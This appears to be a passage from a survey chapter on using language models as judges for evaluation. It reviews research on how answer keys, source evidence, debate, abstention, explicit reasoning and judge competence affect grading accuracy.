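Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed most of the article's benefit, probably because a reference summary covers only part of the article. If another summary includes a true detail that the reference omits, a judge comparing the two summaries will find no support for it. The article does support it, but the judge seems to have relied on the easier comparison. Extra evidence can't lower the best accuracy a judge could reach, so the loss comes from how this judge used the reference. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores, but all the runs used one dataset, one judge and the matcher. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped.

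The form of the evidence had smaller effects. When the source sentences were numbered and the judge had to cite one for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and recall hardly changed. Hiding the source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy on long documents from 0.700 to 0.665.

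### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

A wrong verdict does more damage if another system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own outputs after reading a judge's complaints, and then scored the revisions without using a judge. One dataset was IFEval, whose instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The others were HaluEval's questions and the maths problems in GSM8K. As a control, they also told the models to revise without giving any feedback. The table shows the results after one round, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

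| Feedback | IFEval: constraints passed | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From the answer key or checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's feedback was much worse than no feedback. The models fixed about as many constraints with it as without it (90 and 98), but they broke 331 instead of 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the models broke the rest while making other changes. Over three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of constraints passed fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

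Few people would build a judge that, like this one on IFEval, sees neither the instruction nor the requirements. A more realistic mistake is to show the judge the user's request but not the developer's rules in the system prompt. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the constraints from the request shown to the judge. Revising on the judge's advice still lowered the pass rate by 8 percentage points, while a bare instruction to revise raised it by 6. The test was exploratory, but two repeats gave almost the same result. The revising models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), and stronger ones might ignore more of the bad advice.

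Results on the other two datasets were more mixed. On HaluEval, the blind judge did no worse than the bare instruction to revise, within the margin of error. On GSM8K, that instruction did the most harm, because the model changed many correct solutions. Gemini's complaints about arithmetic were unreliable even when it could see the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge instead, scores rose by 6 to 16 points on all three datasets. So a judge needs both the evidence and the ability to use it. A team that feeds a judge's complaints back into a system should compare the result with revision alone.

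### When the judge has the evidence and misuses it

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how judges fail when they have the evidence. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with the text they were supposed to be based on. The judge has to apply four criteria in order. It first checks whether a refusal to answer is justified, then compares the two responses on faithfulness to the text, completeness and conciseness, moving to the next criterion only if the responses are equal on the previous one.

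A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 20 models was OpenAI's o1, with 55.3%. Its scores varied widely:

| What separates the two responses | o1's score |
|---|---|
| One wrongly refuses to answer | 96% |
| One rightly refuses to answer | 48% |
| Faithfulness, in answers to questions | 84% |
| Faithfulness, in summaries | 59% |
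| Completeness, in answers to questions | 48% |
| Completeness, in summaries | 64% |
| Conciseness, in answers to questions | 15% |
| Conciseness, in summaries | 27% |

A score of 15% is worse than guessing, so o1 must have systematically preferred the longer answers. It also tended to prefer an answer to a refusal. When the text contained no answer and one response correctly said so, o1 reliably chose that response less than half the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so only 23% of the time. A benchmark that used such a judge would reward models for making up answers.

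Telling the judges which criterion mattered for each pair made only a small difference, so confusion about the four-step procedure doesn't explain most of the errors. Some correct verdicts may also have been lucky. Xu, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six of the judges gave for their correct verdicts. When they counted as correct only the verdicts that rested on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. That number is only a rough guide, because GPT-4o was itself acting as a judge. Accuracy also tended to fall as the source and especially the responses got longer.

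Small specialised tools did well on the narrower task of checking facts against a text. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that detects unsupported claims, scored 70% on faithfulness in summaries, 11 points above o1. But it scored only 20% on justified refusals, so it couldn't replace a general judge.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores probably understate what current judges can do. Models wrote some of the flawed responses, and the errors in these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Every judge saw the text, so the benchmark can't measure how much it helped. The results do show that a judge can score far below a ceiling that is close to 100%.

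### Letting the judge look for evidence

The designer of a benchmark often can't collect all the relevant evidence beforehand. You and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the record of a run leaves out part of what happened, such as the contents of a file the agent edited. In the other, the verdict depends on an outside fact that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge that only reads its input can't solve either problem, so researchers have built judges that look for evidence before they decide. You and colleagues use the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" for these and some related systems. They describe the process as a loop:

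1. The judge starts with a state s₀, which contains the output and any context it received.
2. It chooses an action aₜ on the basis of its current state sₜ. The action might be to open a file, query a database or search the web.
3. It receives an observation oₜ and adds it to the state, which becomes sₜ₊₁.
4. When it stops, it gives a verdict based on the final state.

For the restaurant booking, the judge could query the reservation database after reading the screenshots. The successful and failed runs would then look different, which would remove the 60% ceiling.

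You et al.'s definition also includes systems in which several judges criticise each other's reasoning without consulting anything new. Such criticism may help the judges use their evidence better, but it can't overcome the limits of that evidence. You et al. compared five judges that fit their definition on three benchmarks and reported uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured preferences, where there may be little to look up, so they say that evidence-seeking judges need separate tests.

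*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses an agent running on GPT-5.5 as its judge. The judge starts in a fresh process for each case, opens the files that the tested agent delivered, views images one at a time, and goes back through the record of the run when something looks suspicious. One author also spot-checked the verdicts against the record.

*OpenComputer* (2026) offers a rough comparison between reading a system's state and inferring it. Human annotators labelled 120 completed computer tasks. A program that read the application's state directly agreed with them on 113 tasks, or 94%. A language model that worked from the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95, or 79%. The model had to infer whatever was outside the visible part of a window. But the program and the model differ in more than their access to evidence, so the 15-point gap doesn't isolate the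 effect of that access. A better test would give the same judge the screenshots alone and then the screenshots plus the application's state.

Looking things up can also introduce mistakes. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one from a different item. There were 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source, and 7.5 with the true one. A judge that searches the web and reads the wrong page may therefore do worse than one that doesn't search. Saving the pages and query results the judge used would let a person check for this and let another tester rerun the judge on the same evidence after a website changes.

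### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

Debate is a way to get evidence to a judge that can't look for it. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a common experiment, described in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the models debate questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Both debaters read the source text, but the judge sees only the transcript of their debate. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

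According to the paper, a judge that can't read the text has to rely on the quality of the arguments. But the transcript also gives the judge information from the text. If one debater quotes the sentence that answers the question, the judge has the evidence, but it can't check that the quotation is accurate and in context. The method therefore works better if a program checks each quotation against the text and the other debater can quote a passage in reply.

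This explanation fits the early results reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges that couldn't see the text, and that debaters optimised to be persuasive helped them more. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gains came from passing on evidence rather than from better checking. If the text is short enough for the judge to read, it makes sense to show the judge the text first.

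Elasky and colleagues' own experiments are about the judge's ability. Their judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In debate, one model defended its solution and a critic said whether it agreed. Debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. In those three pairings, it raised F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points and reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

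In the three successful pairings, the critics were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims instead of just summarising them. A critic can, for example, find an input that makes a program fail. The judge had both the problem and the program, so it could in principle have found that input itself, but checking a counterexample is much easier than finding one. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique may be enough. With only five pairings, however, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of these two conditions from the general strength of the models.

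Carro and colleagues tested debate on 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without a hidden text, so whatever they told the judge came from their training. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Consultancy left accuracy at about 50%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only two choices and the debate group started below chance.

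The model judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The models gained less possibly because they could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left the debaters little to add. If so, debate helped where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, much as it did on QuALITY.

### Letting the judge abstain

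When no one can supply the missing evidence, a judge that can abstain doesn't have to guess. In the benchmark above, half of the runs end on a clear page and the other half all look the same. A judge that must give a verdict on every run can't exceed 80% accuracy. One that abstains on the unclear half can be right every time it gives a verdict, at a commit rate of 50%.

This only works if the judge notices that something is missing, and models are often bad at this. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 250 questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado, written with the help of the state agency's training materials. Many ask whether a worker who quit or lost a job is eligible for benefits. For 56% of the questions, they took a complete case and removed one to four facts that the decision depends on, so the right answer was "inconclusive".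 The models always had the relevant law and official guidance.

With an ordinary prompt, four AI systems were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases but recognised only 8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM) to 30% (GPT-5.2) of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Gaps were harder to detect when fewer facts were missing. GPT-5.2 withheld a decision in 70% of cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet did so in only 7% of cases with one. Sonnet also denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none included a fact that would disqualify the worker.

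The ordinary prompt is partly to blame. It asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention that a case might be inconclusive. Afane and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to say so when critical information was missing:

| Model | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, stricter prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, stricter prompt |
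|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

All three models got much better at recognising incomplete cases. But GPT-5.2 also began to withhold judgment on complete cases, where it had enough information to decide, and its accuracy on them fell by 17 points.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often evidence is missing. If c is the share of complete cases, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy is 0.85c + 0.30(1 − c) with the ordinary prompt and 0.68c + 0.90(1 − c) with the stricter one. The stricter prompt is more accurate when c is below about 0.78. In Afane and colleagues' sample, fewer than half of the cases were complete, so the stricter prompt was far better. For a benchmark in which 90% of the records are complete, it would lower accuracy from about 80% to 70%. A designer might still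 prefer it if a wrong verdict does more harm than an unnecessary abstention.

Afane and colleagues did better with a checklist. One model call lists the legal requirements that apply to the case. A second marks each requirement as satisfied, quoting the relevant fact, or as unaddressed. A third reviews the marks and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. If none could, the system gives a verdict. Otherwise, it names the missing facts. Running on Sonnet 4.5, the system was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When a single call did all three jobs, it was right on 83% of complete cases and 75% of incomplete ones, so separating the steps seems to help, though it costs more.

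The same approach could work for a benchmark's judge, and a judge that seeks evidence could use the list of missing facts to decide what to look up. But Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by deleting facts, whereas real records are more often vague or contradictory. They also had an official guide to what an adjudicator needs to know. Most benchmarks have nothing like it, so the designer would have to write the list of required evidence for each type of task.

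Abstentions also make models harder to compare. If one agent's runs often end without a confirmation page, the judge will abstain on more of them, and dropping those runs could make that agent look better or worse than it is. Reporting each agent's commit rate next to its score makes the problem visible. A person can then review a sample of the abstentions, or the designer can change the benchmark to record the missing evidence.

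## Judging with and without an answer key

A maths problem contains everything needed to work out its answer, so an ideal judge could grade any solution without an answer key. Real judges still make mistakes on such problems because their ability is limited. A key can make up for this, since comparing an answer with a key is usually easier than solving the problem.

### The judge as a solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without an answer key as a solver that works out its own answer and accepts the candidate's if the two match. The judge finds the right one of k possible answers with probability c, its "competence". Chen and colleagues assume that the candidate's answer doesn't influence the judge's, and that a wrong judge is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

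If the candidate's answer is right, the judge accepts it whenever the judge solves the question, so the judge's true positive rate is c. If the candidate's answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only if the judge makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

Chen and colleagues measure a judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this is the same as balanced accuracy, (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Substituting the two rates gives

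AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

On questions with four options, a judge with a competence of 0.25 is guessing. It accepts 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.50. A judge with a competence of 0.70 accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.80.

With free-text answers, k is very large and two wrong answers rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.85 for the same judge. Nearly all of its errors occur when it rejects a correct answer because it did not find that answer itself.

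### Shared mistakes and question difficulty

Judges' mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the wrong answers. Models trained on similar data tend to choose the same plausible wrong answer, and a judge can also copy a mistake from the answer it is grading. GPT-4 often did this even when Zheng and colleagues told it to solve the problem first.

If ρ is the probability that the judge's answer matches a wrong candidate answer, then

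AUC = (1 + c − ρ) / 2

For the judge with a competence of 0.70, ρ is 0.10 when its mistakes are spread evenly over four options. If all its mistakes matched the candidate's, ρ would be 0.30 and the AUC would fall to 0.70. A judge with a competence of 0.40 and a ρ of 0.40 would have an AUC of 0.50, no better than a coin flip, even though it solves more questions than a guesser. A competence above 1/k is therefore necessary for a useful judge under this model, but it isn't sufficient. (Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can achieve.)

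Differences in question difficulty can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the tested model gets 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. A judge could accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one, without reading the answers. It would accept 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so its AUC would be 0.80. Yet it would give every model the same score and could never choose between two answers to the same question.

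Chen and colleagues remove this effect by comparing correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This requires several answers per question, with at least one right and one wrong.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet as a judge of answers from Claude Haiku, a smaller model. They measured Sonnet's competence by having it answer the questions itself, and used the formula to predict the highest AUC it could reach:

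| Task | Possible answers | Questions Sonnet solved | Highest AUC predicted | AUC measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 27% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions | Free text | 57% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 4 | 63% | 0.751 | 0.735 |

On research mathematics, Sonnet was barely better than guessing at solving the questions and no better than guessing at judging the answers. On the factual questions, its AUC was 0.855 before correcting for difficulty, which removed about a third of its apparent advantage over chance. The graduate science figure isn't corrected for difficulty because there was only one answer per question.

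In one case, with Haiku judging answers to graduate science questions, the AUC was 0.794, above the formula's predicted limit of 0.694. Chen and colleagues suggest that difficulty may have inflated the measurement, or that seeing a worked answer may have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. Both explanations are plausible, but the second would make the theory harder to test, because Haiku's accuracy when solving questions alone would understate its competence as a judge.

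Four judges from other developers also did better on factual questions than on mathematics. Their AUCs were 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions and 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics, where they solved 8% to 21% of the questions. Chen and colleagues call the mathematics results near-random, but 0.31 is well below chance, as it would be if the judge often shared the candidate's mistakes. On graduate science, MiMo-7B solved 42% of the questions but had an AUC of only 0.47. Qwen-7B's AUC on factual questions was 0.77, above the predicted limit of about 0.67. None of these figures are corrected for difficulty, so they support the broad pattern better than the exact formula.

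Anyone using the formula also has to count the questions the judge fails to finish. Sonnet was right on 84% of the graduate science questions it answered, but only 63% of all of them. The higher figure would predict an AUC of up to 0.89 instead of 0.75.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which judges decided which changes to a model's written instructions to keep. The two judges whose AUCs weren't clearly above chance had false-accept rates of 33% and 50%. One judge whose AUC was clearly above chance accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected 44% of the helpful ones, and the final instructions did no better than those produced by accepting changes at random. The trial had only two or three runs per condition, so these results are only suggestive.

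### When checking is easier than solving

The formula applies to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. Even there, it underestimates how well a judge can do when the judge can check an answer without solving the whole question. For example, a judge can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 with one multiplication, which is easier than finding them. Chen and colleagues give units, boundary conditions and single steps of a supplied proof as other examples of easy checks.

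Many of these checks can help a judge reject wrong answers but not confirm correct ones. A speed given in kilograms must be wrong, but a speed given in metres per second may still be the wrong number. Other checks do both. Multiplying the factors shows whether a factorization is correct, and checking every step shows whether a proof is valid. A rubric can also give the judge a standard it didn't have to work out, if the criteria are specific enough to decide the case.

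### Giving the judge a key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a judge grades badly when it can't answer the question. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions: 160 new ones about business and finance, and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts labelled each answer as right or wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% without a clear verdict.

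Each judge saw pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, in both orders. It had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, depending on whether the judge had answered the question correctly when tested on it:

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
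| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

A reference answer written by the judge helped a great deal when the judge could answer the question, but didn't help when it couldn't. Human-written references helped in both cases. With a human reference, GPT-4o judged nearly as well on questions it had got wrong as on those it had got right, so harder-to-compare answers don't fully explain its low scores without a reference on the questions it got wrong.

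The table also shows that a judge can grade poorly even when it is able to solve the question. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly. Writing the answer down before grading raised the kappa to 0.78, which suggests that GPT-4o often graded without using its ability to solve the question.

The scores with human references may be a little too high. The analysts who labelled the answers had the same references, so an error in a reference could mislead them and the judge in the same way.

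A model can write the answer key, but a person has to check it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, references that it wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in their MT-Bench sample were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3.

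Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with a good answer key can beat a strong judge with a key it wrote itself. When judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own scored 0.52. A good key narrows the gap between judges but doesn't always close it. In the pairwise test, Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.64.

Newer models show a stronger version of this effect on school exams. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the full marking guide, switching to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 barely changed the scores. Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the guide removed. He measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores due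 to differences between answers, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with only the official answer, but 0.628 with neither. Removing the official answer also raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

Lin had no human graders, so reliability here means agreement between models, which could all be wrong together. He included the official answers and blank sheets as checks. With the full guide, the official answers averaged 99% of full marks and the blank sheets always got zero. The judges could therefore recognise extreme cases, but these checks are weaker evidence of how well they grade answers that deserve half marks.

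Even a correct key can be incomplete, as the reference summaries in Kumar and colleagues' test were. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same problem in short-answer grading. Averaging several judges doesn't fix the problem, because they all work from the same incomplete key.

### When the judge overrides the key

A key is useful only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. If the original answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a "plausible" swap changes the key to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, while a "random" swap changes it to an unrelated person from the same dataset. The judge then grades one answer that names Buffon and one that matches the new key. It should accept only the answer that matches the key, even when the key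 is false.

They tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. Some of the largest drops in accuracy came on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original key (random-swap test) | Random swap | Original key (plausible-swap test) | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 36% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% | 99% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 99% | 49% | 92% | 73% |
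| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99% | 85% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test, and one that ignored the key and graded from memory would score zero. Llama scored 36%, so it sometimes accepted the true answer even though that answer contradicted the key. Across all the judges, the biggest problem was rejecting answers that matched the swapped key.

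Several results suggest that the judges relied on what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues replaced the key with an answer that matched the judge's own, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the swapped-in person was famous, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. Their comparisons of models by size fit that conclusion, but the problem is much smaller for at least some reasoning models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in any of its eight tests, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B was much more robust than the ordinary version.

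Prompting helped GPT-4o less. A more direct instruction to follow the key reduced its drop on SciQ with random swaps from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66 points, but reduced the drop with plausible swaps from 22 to 18. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the key is absurd, writing out the reasoning gives the model's own beliefs more weight.

Judges can also follow a wrong key too closely. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution sometimes awarded almost no marks to correct student answers. Krumdick and colleagues' wrong references had a similar effect. One possible reason Lee and colleagues' results differed is that a model may firmly remember a science fact but have no stored answer to a new calculation. The wrong solutions also looked reasonable,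 whereas many of the random swaps were absurd.

### Prior belief against evidence

Fact-checking raises the same conflict, with a source text in place of an answer key. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether claims were true, without showing them any evidence. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then gave the model accurate evidence if its initial verdict was wrong and false evidence if that verdict was right.

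All seven models corrected fewer of their confident errors than of their uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V3, with the best overall balance, corrected 41% of its confident errors and 67% of its uncertain ones, and it kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts when the evidence was false. Llama 3 8B corrected 31% of its confident errors but abandoned 70% of its confident correct verdicts, so false evidence changed its confident verdicts more often than true evidence did.

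Accuracy without evidence was a poor guide to this behaviour. Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy of any model without evidence, at 88%, but fell to 45% after seeing the false evidence. In a separate comparison of Llama 3 models, the 70B version balanced the two risks much better than the 8B version. All of these are older models. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence, which may contradict a claim more directly than the real evidence supports it, so the rates for true and false evidence are not fully comparable.

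Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model resists false evidence, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge resists a false key. Both choices make sense, because a fact-checker should find out whether a claim is true, while a judge with a key usually has to decide whether an answer matches it. A benchmark designer who wants to find errors in the key could ask the judge to report separately whether the answer matches the key and whether the key looks wrong. The judge could then flag a suspicious key without changing the score.

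### What explicit reasoning adds

A judge that reasons before its verdict has a better chance of solving the question or checking the answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured the effect by turning the reasoning mode of three small Qwen 3 models on and off. They used the four parts of RewardBench and showed each pair of answers in both orders. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters:

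| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95% | 60% | 84% | 77% |
| No reasoning, with a reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 93% | 69% | 95% | 79% |
| Reasoning | 96% | 79% | 88% | 96% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead of having it reason raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. Reasoning also raised the consistency of verdicts from 83% to 91% when the answers swapped places. But on safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't deduce. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 47% on hard chat even with reasoning, so some models are too weak for reasoning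 to help.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined, reasoning did harm when it led the judge to consider irrelevant material. They propose a router that uses the reasoning mode for only some comparisons, to keep the total cost within a budget.

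With current models, users can often choose how much reasoning a judge does, but more reasoning doesn't always improve its judgments. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,400 to 10,400 reasoning tokens left its agreement on 200 gradings at 84%, while the cost rose from $7 to $29. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 84% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges on computer tasks, reports that most scores improve with more reasoning, but some models do better with none than with a little. Some judges also became too optimistic about whether a subgoal was feasible.

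A better procedure can improve a judge more than extra reasoning does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes judges that fail to notice facts missing from clinical notes. High reasoning effort raised a judge's score for detecting omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, while checking each fact in a separate call, without reasoning, raised it to 0.786. Lin found that when a judge had the full marking guide, extra reasoning changed the average score it gave by at most 0.6% of full marks, though it did make repeated grades more consistent.

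### When ability is the limit and when evidence is

Comparing judges on the same labelled sample can show whether their errors come from limited ability or missing evidence. If a stronger model or more reasoning improves the verdicts without any new input, the original judge's ability was at least part of the problem, as it was when GPT-OSS-120B improved on proofs. If judges of very different strength do equally badly and all improve when given a source, missing evidence is the more likely cause, as it was for the three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested with and without source documents.

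An improvement from an answer key is harder to interpret, because a key can make up for either limited ability or missing information. For a self-contained maths problem, the key saves the judge from solving the problem but adds nothing that an ideal judge couldn't work out. For the restaurant booking, a note that the reservation failed adds a fact missing from the screenshots. A stronger judge might eventually replace the key if a careful expert could reach the verdict from the judge's input alone. Otherwise, the designer has to supply the missing fact.

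## Using a judge to choose among several models' answers

Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, model B answers 650 correctly, and both are right on 550. Then only A is right on 150 questions, only B on 100, and neither on 200. A judge that always picked a correct answer when there was one would get 800 questions right. The pair's oracle accuracy is therefore 80%, ten percentage points above A's score.

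A judge that picks one of the two answers can only change the result on the 250 questions that exactly one model gets right. To match A, it has to choose correctly on 150 of them, or 60%:

| Share of the 250 chosen correctly | Total questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 675 | 67.5% |
| 60% | 700 | 70.0% |
| 80% | 750 | 75.0% |
| 100% | 800 | 80.0% |

At 50%, using the judge is worse than using A alone, because the judge discards 75 of A's correct answers and gains only 50 from B.

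### The break-even rule

Let a be the share of questions that only the better model gets right, b the share that only the other model gets right, and j the share of these questions on which the judge chooses correctly. Then

gain over the better model = (a + b) × j − a

and the judge helps only if j is greater than a / (a + b). Always picking A would achieve exactly that accuracy, so the judge has to do better than someone who knows which model is stronger and doesn't read the answers.

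A weaker second model makes this harder. If B got only 500 questions right, including 450 that A also got right, the judge would need to be right more than 83% of the time, and a perfect judge would add only five points. More overlap between the models' correct answers has a similar effect. If A and B kept their original scores but were both right on 630 questions, the threshold would be 78% and a perfect judge would add two points.

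It is best to measure j on the models' actual answers. A judge might pick A on 95% of the questions only A gets right, but pick B on only 20% of those only B gets right. In the original example, this judge gains 20 answers from B and loses 7.5 of A's, so it adds 1.25 points. On a test set where each model is the correct one half the time, it would score 57.5% and seem to fall short of the 60% threshold.

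For any number of models, the judge's accuracy is the oracle accuracy multiplied by the share of solvable questions on which it picks a correct answer. To beat the best model, that share has to exceed the best model's accuracy divided by the oracle accuracy, which is 87.5% in the example. This is equivalent to the 60% threshold, except that it also counts the 550 questions on which the judge couldn't pick a wrong answer.

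*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on answers from fairly recent models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Opus did best, fixing 76.8%, and at least one model fixed 84.4% (the oracle accuracy). To beat Opus alone, the judge therefore had to choose a correct fix for more than 91% of the bugs that at least one model had fixed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so for 92.7% of them, giving a final score of 78.2%.

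So a judge can beat the best single model, but here the margin was only seven bugs, less than a fifth of the possible gain. Some of that margin could be luck. For example, if the judge's chosen answers fixed 20 bugs that Opus didn't but failed to fix 13 that Opus did, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 30% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model and older than all three candidates, so a stronger judge might do better.

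### Judges that favor the stronger model

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested judges on pairs of answers to maths questions. Eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, answered questions from three datasets. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, and could mark both, either or neither as correct.

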